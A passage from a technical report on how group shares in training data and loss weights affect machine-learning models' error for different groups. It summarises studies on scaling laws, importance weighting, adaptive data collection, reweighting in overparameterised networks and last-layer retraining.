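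For two groups, the formula can also be written in terms of effective shares:

1 ÷ effective sample size = (B's effective share)² ÷ (number of examples from B) + (A's effective share)² ÷ (number of examples from A)

This version shows which new data would help. If the developer keeps the effective shares equal and collects 100 more examples from B, the effective sample size rises from 360 to about 655. With 100 more from A instead, it rises only to 364. No number of extra examples from A could raise it above 400, because the 100 examples from B would still make up half of the average.

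*Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, a guide to survey software, warns that Kish's measure rests on "extremely restrictive assumptions" and counts only the loss of precision from unequal weights. *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* notes that unequal weights can be quite efficient when some groups vary much more than others, as industries do in business surveys. Kish's measure describes the precision of an average, such as the weighted training loss, and does not directly predict the error of a model trained on that loss.

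Rolf and colleagues prove a more general result about how precisely different combinations of weights and training shares estimate the weighted loss of a given model. Unless the weights already have an ideal form, another combination with the same effective shares gives a more precise estimate from the same number of examples. A group's ideal weight is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of its losses, and its ideal training share is proportional to that standard deviation multiplied by the effective share the developer wants.

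If losses vary equally in both groups, the ideal weights are equal. A developer who wants equal effective shares and can collect 1,000 examples should collect 500 from each group and leave the weights at one. If the standard deviation of B's losses is twice that of A's, the developer should collect about 667 examples from B and 333 from A, and give each example from B half the weight of one from A. This lowers the variance of the estimated loss by 10% compared with collecting 500 from each. Survey statisticians have planned samples on this principle since Neyman's work in the 1930s. The proof supports collecting more data over reweighting, but it doesn't guarantee a more accurate model, because it covers the estimated loss of one fixed model and training searches through many.

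### How group error falls with more data

To plan a collection, a developer needs to know how much each group's error will fall as examples arrive. Rolf and colleagues model this with a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to the amount of training data. For each group:

group error ≈ σ² ÷ (examples from the group)^p + τ² ÷ (examples from all groups)^q + δ

The three parts are a group-size term, a total-size term and a floor:

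- The group-size term, σ² ÷ (examples from the group)^p, is the error that only the group's own examples can reduce. A large σ² means the group needs a lot of its own data.
- The total-size term, τ² ÷ (examples from all groups)^q, is the error that anyone's examples can reduce.
- The floor, δ, is the error that would remain with unlimited data, for instance because the inputs leave out something that matters.

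The exponents p and q set how quickly more data helps. With p = 0.5, a group needs four times as many examples to halve its group-size term. With p = 1, it needs twice as many.

Suppose recovery time increases with age in the same way for groups A and B, but patients in B take longer at every age. Patients from both groups help estimate the effect of age, but only patients from B help estimate how long recovery takes in B at a given age. Rolf and colleagues show that a group's error in this kind of linear model has one term that shrinks as the group's own number of examples grows and another that shrinks as the total grows. The total-size term disappears if a developer trains a separate model for each group. If group membership makes no difference to the prediction and the model takes this into account, the group-size term disappears and each group's share of the training data does not matter.

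The law leaves out direct conflict between groups. In the crude model that predicts one recovery time for everybody, more examples from B pull the prediction away from A's true average, and collecting more data at the same shares never fixes this. Under the law, every group reaches its floor with enough data, whatever the shares. That assumption is reasonable for a model flexible enough to treat the groups differently where necessary.

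### The best training shares

Given the law, Rolf and colleagues derive the training shares that minimise aggregate error for a fixed total number of examples:

best training share of a group = (its population share × its σ²)^(1/(p + 1)) ÷ (the sum of the same power over all groups)

The total-size term and the floor do not appear in the formula because they do not depend on how the total is divided. The formula assumes that all groups have the same exponent.

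Suppose a developer can collect 10,000 examples for a population that is 90% A and 10% B. Assume both groups have the same constants, with σ² = 1, and that p = 0.5. B's part of the formula is 0.1^(2/3) ≈ 0.215 and A's is 0.9^(2/3) ≈ 0.932, so the best share of training data for B is 0.215 ÷ (0.215 + 0.932), or about 19%. The table keeps only the group-size term.

| Training share of B | Error on A | Error on B | Aggregate error, shares 90/10 |
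|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (proportional) | 1.05% | 3.16% | 1.26% |
| 19% (best) | 1.11% | 2.29% | 1.23% |
| 31% | 1.20% | 1.80% | 1.26% |
| 50% (equal) | 1.41% | 1.41% | 1.41% |

Matching the population's proportions in the training data does not minimise the population's error, because extra data from a group brings diminishing returns. With 9,000 examples from A and 1,000 from B, one more example from B lowers B's error 27 times as much as one more from A lowers A's. B counts for a ninth as much as A in the aggregate, so the example from B reduces aggregate error three times as much. Replacing examples from A with examples from B therefore lowers aggregate error until B makes up 19% of the data.

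Aggregate error falls by only about 3%, but the error on B falls by 27%. The developer can increase B's share further, since any share between 10% and about 31% keeps aggregate error at or below its level under proportional sampling. At 31%, the error on B is 43% lower. Equal shares raise aggregate error by about 12% compared with proportional sampling, while cutting the error on B by about 55%.

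These percentages are upper limits, because a real model's error also includes a term for total dataset size and a floor. If those two added five percentage points to each group's error, the best share would still be 19%, but equal shares would raise aggregate error by only 2.4% and cut the error on B by 21%.

How hard each group is to learn can matter as much as its size. If B's σ² were four times A's, B's best share would rise to 37%. If it were a quarter of A's, B's best share would fall to about 8%, below its share of the population. Rolf and colleagues prove that, with two groups, the smaller one should get more than its population share if its σ² is at least as large as the other's, and less than half of the examples if its σ² is no larger than the other's. With many groups and equal constants, every group of below-average size should get at least its population share, and so should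 some larger groups. For example, in a population divided 68%, 30%, 1% and 1%, with p = 1, the 30% group should get about 35% of the examples.

So a developer who only wants to minimise aggregate error can still have a reason to over-sample a minority. A group's small size alone does not justify giving it a low share of the training data.

### Tests on five datasets

Rolf and colleagues tested these ideas on five datasets with two groups each. They kept the training set size fixed, varied one group's share from 0 to 100%, and repeated each setting ten times. They combined these results with runs of different sizes to estimate the scaling law. The last column of the table gives the fitted exponent of the group-size term for each group.

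| Dataset | What the model predicts | Groups | Fitted exponent p |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4 | Whether the subject of a photo moves by air or land | Animals / vehicles | 0.47 / 0.54 |
| ISIC | Whether a skin lesion is malignant | Patients 55 and over / under 55 | 0.20 / 0.13 |
| Goodreads | A book's rating, from the text of a review | History / fantasy | 0.07 / 0.02 |
| Mooc | Whether an online student earns a certificate | Secondary education or less / more | 0.14 / 0.07 |
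| Adult | Whether a person earns over $50,000 | Women / men | 0.02 / 0.21 |

Aggregate loss changed little over the middle range of training shares, though individual groups' losses could change considerably. This agrees with the theory that a developer often has a wide choice of shares with nearly the same aggregate error. Aggregate loss rose steeply only when a group was scarce. On CIFAR-4 this happened when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training images, and on the skin images when older patients made up less than 20%. On every dataset, the best mix included some examples from both groups.

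The fitted exponents give less support to the exact figure of 19%. Only CIFAR-4 has exponents near 0.5, and the researchers chose its population shares themselves, since the fraction of the world's photos that show animals is unknown. Doubling a group's examples lowers the group-size term by 29% at an exponent of 0.5, but by only about 5% at 0.07. On the three datasets without images, the fitted curves depended more on the total number of examples than on which group they came from. The exponents also differed between groups, although the formula uses the same exponents for every group, and very different constants could fit the same data. Rolf and colleagues warn against reading the estimates as absolute values.

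The experiments also compared changing each group's share of the training data with changing its weight in the loss. Weighting helped most when one group was almost absent from the training data, and its benefit shrank as the shares approached their best values. For the skin and CIFAR-4 images, group DRO reduced group losses more than sampling in proportion to the population did. Loss weights had little effect on Mooc and Adult and made the Goodreads model worse. In practice, then, weights seem partly to make up for a poor mix of data, and they work less well than a better mix would.

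In a further experiment on Goodreads, the researchers tested whether a small pilot sample could guide a larger collection. They drew 2,500 history reviews and 2,500 fantasy reviews, fitted the scaling law, and calculated which shares should minimise worst-group error, the larger of the two groups' errors, in a new sample. They then drew a new sample with those shares, trained a model on it, and compared it with models trained on samples drawn in proportion to the population and in equal numbers from each group. They repeated the procedure ten times for each of four sample sizes. On average, the calculated shares gave the lowest worst-group error at every size without raising aggregate error.

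The fitted shares varied widely across the ten pilots. For a new sample of 5,000 reviews, the recommended share of history ranged from 0.02% to 4%, and the best share in hindsight was 1%. For 40,000 reviews, eight times the size of the pilot, the recommended share ranged from 0.002% to 82%, and the best was 7%. A developer has only one pilot, and with an unlucky one could have filled most of the new dataset with the wrong genre. Rolf and colleagues recommend treating such estimates as one signal among several, especially when the planned sample is much larger than the pilot.

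More data can also make a model worse, which the scaling law does not allow for. The skin images came from several studies, and one of them, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all showing benign lesions. Rolf and colleagues trained one model with these images and one without, and tested both on images from the other studies. The model trained with SONIC ranked a malignant lesion above a benign one 89.0% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the model trained without it. Many SONIC images contain colourful dots, so a model may learn to recognise the study from the dots instead of learning to recognise the disease.

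Borza and colleagues found in experiments that over-sampling an under-represented group sometimes produced classifiers that were more biased against it, and that datasets that matched the population more closely often led to less fair classifiers. Sampling strategies designed to make the classifier fair often took extra examples from majority groups. These results concern differences between groups, and a gap can widen while both groups improve, so error for the small group may still have fallen. But the results contradict the common assumption that filling a quota for a group will close its gap.

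Borza and colleagues describe an earlier analysis that divides unfairness into three sources with different remedies. If the model is too simple to fit a group, the developer needs a more flexible model. If the estimates for a group are noisy, more examples from that group will help. If the inputs say too little about a group's outcomes, the developer needs to record more about each person. Collecting more examples therefore addresses only the noise. Developers often struggle to tell which source matters most, because the calculation requires knowing how accurate the best possible classifier would be.

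### How far to reweight

Developers often cannot collect more data and must decide how to weight the examples they have. *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) shows that importance weighting, which matches each group's effective share of the training data to its share of the target population, usually puts too much weight on a small group when data are limited. The paper derives the best weight for a linear regression with two groups.

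Suppose a hospital predicts recovery time from 50 patient characteristics, but not from group membership (A or B). Each characteristic has the same effect in both groups, but patients in B take D days longer to recover than patients in A with the same characteristics. Let s be B's share of the training data, t its share of the target population, and w its share of the total training weight, which the developer chooses.

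One part of the error is bias, the error that would remain on average over many training samples. Because the model has only one baseline for everyone, it settles a fraction w of the way from A's baseline to B's. Its predictions are therefore wD days too high for A and (1 − w)D days too low for B. Averaging the squares over the target population gives:

squared bias = (1 − t) × w²D² + t × (1 − w)²D² = D² × [(w − t)² + t(1 − t)]

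The part with t(1 − t) comes from using one baseline for two groups, and no choice of weights can remove it. The rest is zero when w = t, which is importance weighting.

The other part is variance, the error that comes from having drawn one particular training sample. If v is the variance of the unexplained noise in recovery times, then for a large sample of n patients with d characteristics:

variance ≈ v × (d + 1) ÷ (effective sample size) = v × (d + 1) ÷ n × [1 + (w − s)² ÷ (s(1 − s))]

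The effective sample size here is Kish's, and it is largest when w = s, so variance is lowest when the developer leaves the data unweighted. Adding bias and variance and finding the lowest point gives:

best w = (t + ηs) ÷ (1 + η), where η = v(d + 1) ÷ [nD² × s(1 − s)]

This is a weighted average of the target share and the training share, so it always lies between them. Neither end is best because the bias and variance curves are both flat at their lowest points. A small step from w = t towards s immediately reduces variance and adds almost no bias, while a small step from w = s towards t immediately reduces bias and adds almost no variance.

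Suppose B makes up 10% of 1,000 training patients and half of the target population. Patients in B take 5 days longer to recover than patients in A, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 days. Then η is about 0.57 and the best effective share for B is about 36%, which corresponds to a loss weight of about five on B instead of the nine used in full weighting. The expected squared error would be 36.5 with no weights, 34.8 with full weighting and 34.0 with the best weight. With 10,000 patients, the best share rises to 48%, because variance matters less. If the groups differed by only one day, the best share with 1,000 patients would be 13%, since a model fitted mostly to A would do little harm to B.

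Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, extend the result beyond linear regression. For a class of models whose loss has a single valley, they prove that the extra error on the target population is at most:

(a constant) × (w − t)² + (another constant) ÷ (effective sample size)

The weight that minimises this upper limit on the error is again an average of the target share and the training share. It moves closer to the training share when the small group has few examples or when the same model would serve both groups well. Statisticians call such a compromise shrinkage, because it pulls a noisy estimate towards a more stable one. The weight that minimises the limit may not exactly minimise the error itself.

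In a simulation with 2,000 examples, where a group made up 10% of the training data and 50% of the target population, loss was lowest when weighting raised the group's effective share to about 30%. The loss was 0.542 at that share, 0.551 with no weighting and 0.556 with full weighting. These differences are small compared with the standard deviation between repeated runs, which was about 0.04.

Asiaee and Aryan also ran tests on real data with a balanced target population. When Black defendants made up 10% of the training data for predicting reoffending, accuracy was 65.2% without weights, 66.5% with full weighting and 66.8% with shrinkage, so most of the gain came from weighting itself rather than from shrinkage. In a test on the Adult income data, only five of the 500 training examples were women. Accuracy was 82.1% without weights, 81.3% with full weighting and 82.3% with shrinkage. Giving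 five women half of the total weight reduces the effective sample size from 500 to about 20. With so little data, shrinkage mainly prevented the loss of accuracy that full weighting caused.

A developer rarely knows the constants in these formulas, but can find a good weight by trial. Asiaee and Aryan hold out part of the training data, train models with several effective shares between s and t, and choose the model with the lowest loss on the held-out data, weighted to match the target population. Holstege and colleagues use a faster search that can handle many groups. It calculates how a small change in each group's weight would alter the held-out loss, adjusts the weights accordingly, refits the model and repeats.

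Holstege and colleagues applied their search to five existing weighting methods on two image datasets and one text dataset, retraining only the last layer of each network. They compared accuracy with and without the search in all 15 combinations of method and dataset, using the accuracy measure each method aimed to improve. The search produced a statistically significant increase, at the 10% level, in 12 of them. The increase was above 1% in five cases and reached 5.61%. The gains were largest on the smallest dataset, as the theory predicts.

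Choosing the weights also requires data. When Holstege and colleagues kept only a fraction of the larger image dataset, the benefit of choosing the weights peaked at about 10% of the original data and fell at 5%, probably because the part set aside had become too small to show which weights were better. A good choice of weights therefore matters most for a group with very few examples, where a developer also has the least evidence about what to choose.

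### Spending a collection budget step by step

Collecting data avoids this problem but costs money, and some groups cost more to reach than others. In *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets*, the developer first decides how much weight to give the model's performance on each group, then tries to find how many examples to collect from each group to get the highest weighted sum within the budget. Standard software could find these numbers if the developer knew every group's learning curve, which shows how performance on that group changes with the amount of data.

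Learning curves are usually unknown at the start, so the paper proposes a greedy method that learns about them along the way:

1. Train a model on the data collected so far and measure its performance on each group.
2. Use recent measurements to estimate how much each group's performance would improve if the developer spent the next small sum on examples from A, from B, or from any other group.
3. Multiply the improvements by how much each group's performance counts, and add them up for each option.
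4. Spend the money on the option with the highest total, and repeat until the budget runs out.

The method requires only the slope of each curve at the current point, so it is less exposed to the problem in the Goodreads pilot, where small errors in a fitted curve became very large when the researchers extended it to eight times as much data. The paper proves that the greedy method finds the best division if each group has diminishing returns and data from one group do not change the value of data from another. In simulations where the second condition did not hold, the method still came very close to the best division when the steps were small.

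A hypothetical example in the paper shows how much costs can matter. A researcher has $1,000 to label satellite images of deforestation in four countries. Labeling an image costs $2 in country 3 and $1 in the others. Images from one country help the model in the others, but less than local images do. Local images are only half as useful in country 2 as they are in the other countries. Performance is the square root of the effective number of images.

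| Strategy | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Country 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of images | 19.5 | 16.7 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 18.8 |
| Always sample the worst-off country | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Maximise the average | 25.5 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 25.5 | 21.4 |

The strategy with the highest average buys 500 images each from countries 1 and 4 and none from the other two. Country 2 still does better than it would with equal numbers of images, because the money buys 1,000 images instead of 800 and the model learns something useful from all of them. So a group can benefit from a dataset that contains no data from it. But country 3 does worse, solely because its images are expensive. Groups that are costly to reach are often poor, remote or distrustful of researchers, and a rule that maximises the average can neglect them. A developer who objects can count country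 3's performance more heavily, or minimise worst-group error, in which case sampling the worst-off country is the best of these three strategies.

Always sampling the worst-off group can also waste money. In the paper's simulation of genetic risk scores, the researchers trained separate models for people of European and African ancestry and measured the value of offering treatment to those at high predicted risk. They chose settings in which the scores worked better for people of African ancestry, the reverse of the usual pattern. With 500 training pairs, each made up of one person who would develop the disease and one who would not, the value per person was 0.158 for the European group and 1.69 for the African group. With 5,000 pairs, the values were 0.447 and 2.31. Sampling the worst-off group therefore meant always sampling Europeans, even after extra data had almost stopped helping them.

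When the greedy method weighted each group's performance by its share of the population, it took more samples from the African group than proportional sampling did. That raised both the total value across the population and the value for the African group.

A developer often cannot choose which group the next example comes from. A medical study, for example, recruits through hospitals and gets whichever patients agree to take part. Borza and colleagues propose a method for this situation. The developer starts with a rough estimate of the mix of patients at each site, recruits from the site expected to bring the dataset closest to the target mix, and updates the estimate after each round. The method can also favour sites that seem likely to supply people from small groups.

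The greedy method requires training a model at every step, which is expensive for large models, and its estimates of improvement are least reliable for groups with little data. The genetic simulation used a separate model for each of the two groups, so it does not show how well the method works when one large network learns from all groups at once. The paper also questions whether a developer could responsibly collect more of some kinds of data, such as records of people's contact with the police.

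## When changing the mix of groups makes no difference

Quotas, resampling and loss weights are worth choosing carefully only if a group's effective share changes the finished model. In many experiments it changes almost nothing, for one of two reasons. Sometimes training produces nearly the same model whatever the loss weights, even when a different model would reduce one group's high error. The developer then needs a different training method. In other cases, examples from group A improve the model's accuracy on group B as much as examples from B would, so the groups don't need different treatment and the developer can spend the money on better data in general.

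### When weights have something to decide

A loss weight matters only if fitting one example better means fitting another worse. The crude model that predicts one recovery time for everybody faces this tradeoff, so its prediction changes with the weights. A model that is given each patient's group can fit both groups under any weighting.

A model is well specified if some setting of its parameters describes the true relationship for every kind of case. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2022) summarizes a result published by the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira in 2000: with enough data, the ordinary unweighted estimate is the best available for such a model. Every group's data lead to the same parameter values, so weighting doesn't change the values being estimated and only makes the estimate noisier. Weights help when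 the model is too simple, as when a developer fits a straight line to a curved relationship and has to choose where the line should be most accurate.

Large neural networks avoid the trade-off for a different reason. They have enough parameters to fit every training example, including random noise, and developers often train them until they do. Fitting one training example better then doesn't require fitting another worse. But a perfect fit to 100 patients from B doesn't make the model accurate for new patients from B. In such a network, the weights may have no effect even when they are badly needed, whereas in a well-specified model they are unnecessary.

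### Cats, dogs and weights of 256 to 1

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained an image classifier on 5,000 photos of cats and 5,000 of dogs, treating the two classes as the groups. They tried 17 weightings, from counting each cat 256 times as much as each dog to the reverse, and trained for 1,000 passes over the data.

Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the models labelled as dogs. By the end, the weights no longer had any clear relation to that number, and every model's test accuracy lay between 80% and 85%. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image. Models with the same weights but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time, so the weights seem to have mattered no more than the starting point did. (The comparison is rough, since the 82%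 rests on majority votes over nine runs and the 78% on single runs.)

The effect of the weights also faded when Byrd and Lipton mislabelled 5% of the training images, and when they trained BERT, a language model, to identify whether two sentences mean the same. But the BERT models with the more extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle, and developers typically fine-tune BERT for only three or four. Weights can therefore still matter in ordinary practice if training stops early enough. They should also matter for a model that never fits its training data closely, such as a language model trained on most of its text only once.

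### Why training ends in the same place

Suppose a model predicts recovery time by adding a common baseline to an adjustment for the patient's group. It is trained on one patient from group A, who took 10 days to recover, and one from group B, who took 20. Many settings fit both patients perfectly, such as a baseline of 15 with adjustments of −5 for A and +5 for B, or a baseline of 10 with adjustments of 0 and +10.

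Training starts with all three numbers at zero. Each step on A's patient moves the baseline and A's adjustment by the same amount, and each step on B's patient moves the baseline and B's adjustment by the same amount. The baseline therefore always equals the sum of the two adjustments. The only perfect fit that meets this condition has a baseline of 10 and adjustments of 0 for A and 10 for B. A loss weight of nine on B makes the steps on B's patient larger but doesn't change the condition, so training ends at the same three numbers.

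*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that reweighting makes no difference for linear models with more parameters than examples, trained to minimise squared error. The proof also covers weights that change during training, as in group DRO, provided they settle at values above zero. In a check on six images of handwritten digits (five zeros and a one), ordinary training, equal effective shares and group DRO all arrived at the same parameters. For neural networks, the paper proves that the gap between weighted and unweighted predictions shrinks towards zero as the network gets wider. This second proof assumes very wide, fully connected networks trained without early stopping, so it supports the experiments on ordinary networks but doesn't fully explain them.

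Classifiers need a separate argument, because their usual loss never reaches zero. If a model already gets an example right by a margin of m, the loss is roughly e^(−m), and further training keeps raising the margins. Multiplying the loss by nine gives:

9 × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln 9)) ≈ e^(−(m − 2.2))

Counting an example nine times has the same effect as subtracting 2.2 from its margin, which matters less and less as margins grow. Eventually, the boundary between the classes settles as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. That position depends on where the examples lie, so the weight doesn't change it.

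*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves that, for linear classifiers, weights change how quickly training reaches this boundary but not where the boundary is. The paper's upper bound on the remaining distance shrinks only logarithmically with the number of training steps, which fits the slow fading in the BERT experiment. The result holds only if a linear boundary can separate the classes perfectly. Otherwise the model must make some errors, and the weights affect where the boundary ends up.

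### Restoring the effect of weights

Stopping the model from fitting every example lets the loss weights affect the result again. One way to do this is regularisation, which usually means penalising large parameter values. Byrd and Lipton found that such a penalty restored part of the weights' effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, also restored part of it, though they could not say exactly why. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, made no difference, even though developers often use it for the same purpose as a penalty. Byrd and Lipton point out that the effect of a loss weight of nine then depends on the strength of the penalty, a setting with no obvious connection to how much a group should count.

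Reweighting still has little effect if the penalty is weak. Zhai and colleagues prove that if a very wide network gets its training error below ε despite the penalty, its predictions differ from those of the unweighted model by at most an amount proportional to √ε. This helps explain why Sagawa and colleagues often gained little from group DRO unless they kept their models from fitting the training data perfectly. Early stopping can also work, because it ends training before the group weights lose their effect. But Zhai and colleagues cite broad comparisons on realistic tasks in which reweighting methods rarely beat ordinary training, even with early stopping.

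Wang and colleagues replace the exponential loss with one that falls more slowly, for instance as 1/m, where m is the margin. Multiplying that loss by nine gives 9/m, the loss of an example with a ninth of the margin. This ratio stays the same however large the margins grow, so the weight keeps its effect. For one idealised problem with far more dimensions than examples, they prove that the weight should be roughly the cube of the usual one. With 900 examples from A and 100 from B, the weight would be about 729 instead of nine.

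They tested the idea on networks that fitted their training data perfectly. One task was to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, where the smallest combination of sex and hair colour had 33 of the 3,255 training images. The other was to tell cats from dogs, with ten cats for every dog in the training data. The weights had little effect with the usual loss but helped on both tasks with the new one. Accuracy on balanced test sets was up to 9% higher with the weighted new loss than with the weighted usual loss.

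Subsampling, which discards examples from the larger group, avoids the problem because it changes where the training examples lie. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class, the models assigned more test images to the other class. Loss weights meant to offset the imbalance did not correct this shift. Wang and colleagues found that discarding examples from the larger groups was hard to improve on, although it wastes data.

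### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer is a linear model that works on features computed by the earlier layers. In last-layer retraining, a developer trains the network normally, discards its last layer and fits a new one on examples held back from the first round. This takes little compute and requires group labels only for the held-back examples. Earlier studies had reported better worst-group accuracy even when those examples were as unbalanced as the original data, so the method seemed to improve accuracy without a tradeoff.

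In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this on two image datasets and two text datasets. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, setting it separately for each round of training, and kept the amount of data constant. Retraining the last layer clearly helped only when the held-back examples were better balanced than the original data. A last layer retrained at a given ratio did about as well on the worst group as a whole network trained at that ratio, with correlations above 0.9 on two of the datasets.

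The earlier gains therefore had ordinary causes. On a dataset of birds, the held-back examples came from a better balanced source. On two others, an unsuitable way of balancing the classes had weakened the original network, so it had more room to improve. Equal group sizes were not always best either. Sagawa and colleagues had found that equal draws slightly lowered worst-group accuracy on the sentence task, and Hill and colleagues also saw it fall there as the groups approached equal size.

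Loss weights can work in this setting because the last layer often has too few parameters to fit every held-back example. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derive how large the weight should be for two classes whose features follow bell curves of the same shape, using squared error as the loss:

weight on the smaller class = r + (r − 1) × δ ÷ (2π − δ)

Here π is the smaller class's share of the examples, r is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller, and δ is the number of features divided by the number of retraining examples. This weight makes the two classes' errors equal, which also minimises the larger error if raising the weight always lowers one class's error and raises the other's.

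With plenty of data, δ is close to zero and the formula gives the usual weight, r. With 900 examples from one class and 100 from the other, r is nine, but the best weight is about 11.7 with 50 features, 17 with 100 and 33 with 150. With 200 or more features, no weight can equalise the errors, and the best choice is the largest possible weight.

Holstege and colleagues gave nearly the opposite advice, to use less than the full weight when data are scarce. They mostly aimed to minimise average error over a target population, whereas Stromberg and colleagues minimised the error of the worse-served class. The best weights for these two aims differ more when data are scarce.

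Under the same theory, with 100 features and class centres four standard deviations apart, the best weight gives an error of 5.0% on each class, while discarding 800 examples from the larger class gives 9.1%. Discarding data is therefore better when a model can fit every example, and weighting is better when it can't.

Stromberg and colleagues found that the best weight for real photographs did rise as the number of retraining examples fell. With only 20 examples, the formula worked much better than the usual weight in a task where 21% of the faces had straight hair. But to use the formula, a developer has to estimate how many of the features matter. Stromberg and colleagues estimated three for the faces, using a rule of thumb they hope to replace.

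### Groups that gain little from their own data

Changing the mix of examples also helps a developer tell the two problems apart. If a group's accuracy changes with the mix but not with the loss weights, the weights were losing their effect during training. If it changes with neither, the mix probably doesn't matter for that group.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues measured how often this happens in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025). They trained each model on a random sample of a dataset, then trained it further on 11 new sets in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. All the sets for a task were the same size, so each extra example from one group replaced one from the other. The tasks were to tell odd from even digits in coloured images, detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, recognise malignant skin lesions and identify toxic online comments.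 They divided each dataset into two groups in several ways, such as by sex, age or type of scan, and ran each mix nine times.

For every division, Alloula and colleagues fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy against its training share and averaged the two slopes. A slope of 0.10 means that accuracy on a group is about ten percentage points higher when all the new examples come from it than when none do. They report slopes from 0 to 0.14. The table gives a selection from the runs that retrained the whole network, where the largest slope was 0.129.

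| Task | Groups | Accuracy slope |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Side / frontal view | 0.034 |
| Chest X-rays | Portable / fixed scanner | 0.026 |
| Chest X-rays | Under 60 / over 60 | 0.009 |
| Chest X-rays | Women / men | 0.004 |
| Chest X-rays | White / non-white patients | −0.003 |
| Chest X-rays | Random halves | 0.000 |
| Skin lesions | Source of the images | 0.129 |
| Skin lesions | Centre of the body / extremities | 0.082 |
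| Skin lesions | Women / men | 0.058 |
| Skin lesions | Under 50 / over 50 | 0.049 |
| Skin lesions | Random groups | −0.010 |
| Comments | Mention of sexual orientation / none | 0.094 |
| Comments | Mention of race / none | 0.037 |
| Comments | Mention of gender / none | 0.023 |
| Comments | Before / after 2017 | 0.013 |
| Comments | Random halves | 0.008 |

The random divisions produced slopes of up to about 0.01 for the skin images and comments, so a slope that small could be due to chance. By that standard, the mix of men and women mattered for skin lesions but not for chest X-rays. A developer therefore can't tell from one medical task whether a demographic group needs its own data in another. When the researchers retrained only the last layer, no slope exceeded 0.02.

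They then tested three common explanations for the differences: that the mix matters most for groups that were scarce in the initial training, that the initial model did badly on, or that have one label much more common than the other. None held on all three real datasets. Scarcity was not a significant predictor on any of them. Initial accuracy was correlated with sensitivity to the mix on the comments (0.93) and the X-rays (0.52), but not on the skin images (0.06). Uneven labels were a significant predictor only on the comments. These explanations can still be right for a particular dataset, but a developer can't know that in advance.

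### Distance between groups inside the model

Alloula and colleagues propose a different explanation, the latent separation hypothesis, in which the mix matters more the further apart the groups lie in the model's internal representation. This representation is the list of numbers the network computes from each input before its last layer produces an answer. If X-rays of sick men and sick women produce similar numbers, and those of healthy men and women do too, a rule learned from men will also work for women. If the numbers differ by sex, the model needs examples from both.

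In the coloured-digit experiment, a model that separates odd from even digits doesn't need colour, but it must distinguish the digits. In the trained model, the digits under five lay about twice as far from the higher ones as the red digits did from the green. Changing the mix of colours had almost no effect on accuracy, while accuracy on the low or high digits dropped sharply as their share fell. The researchers had given all these groups equal numbers, labels and initial accuracy, so none of the three older explanations could account for the difference.

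They measure separation by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Their theorem assumes that:

- the internal representation stays fixed and only the last layer changes;
- the task has two possible answers;
- the two models under comparison learned from datasets that differ only in their group shares;
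- both models face the same test population.

Suppose that, among cases with the same right answer, the distance between the groups is at most ε. Then for each group:

change in accuracy on the group ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

Both changes are absolute values, and accuracy means the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases. If the groups lie within ε of each other, each also lies within ε of the whole population, so a model's accuracy on a group can differ from its overall accuracy by at most ε. This holds for both models being compared, so a group's accuracy can change by at most 2ε more than overall accuracy does. If ε = 0.03 and the models' overall accuracies are one percentage point apart, a new mix could change a group's accuracy by at most seven points.

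The theorem guarantees that the mix matters little when groups lie close together, but the mix may also matter little when they lie far apart. The limit can be very loose. For the skin images, it was above 50 points, while the largest slope with a retrained last layer was 0.02. The theorem also requires the distance between the full representations, but the researchers estimated the distance for each number in the representation separately and averaged the results. That average can be smaller than the full distance, so the limits calculated from it are not strict guarantees.

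The main support for the hypothesis is experimental. On all three real datasets, groups that were further apart were more sensitive to the mix. The pattern also held when the researchers retrained whole networks or trained them from scratch, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.93. To test whether separation causes the sensitivity, they added a penalty that pushed groups of X-rays closer together inside the model. Separation fell by about 13% and the average slope fell from 0.010 to zero. Overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%, so the slope may have fallen partly because the model got worse.

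A developer can measure how strongly an existing model separates groups before paying for new data. Alloula and colleagues did this with two large X-ray models, each trained on more than a million images. The models separated images most strongly by type of scan. Balancing the new data by view or procedure raised average group accuracy by two to three points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect.

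A model can serve a group badly even when its accuracy for that group has low sensitivity to the mix, because the error may be high for reasons that no mix can fix. An outside auditor can also learn little from equal accuracy about each group's share of the training data. The groups were coarse, and a division into white and non-white patients could hide differences among the many groups it combines. Alloula and colleagues warn that developers could misuse findings of low sensitivity as an excuse not to invest in data from marginalised groups.

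### Why studies of medical and face images disagree

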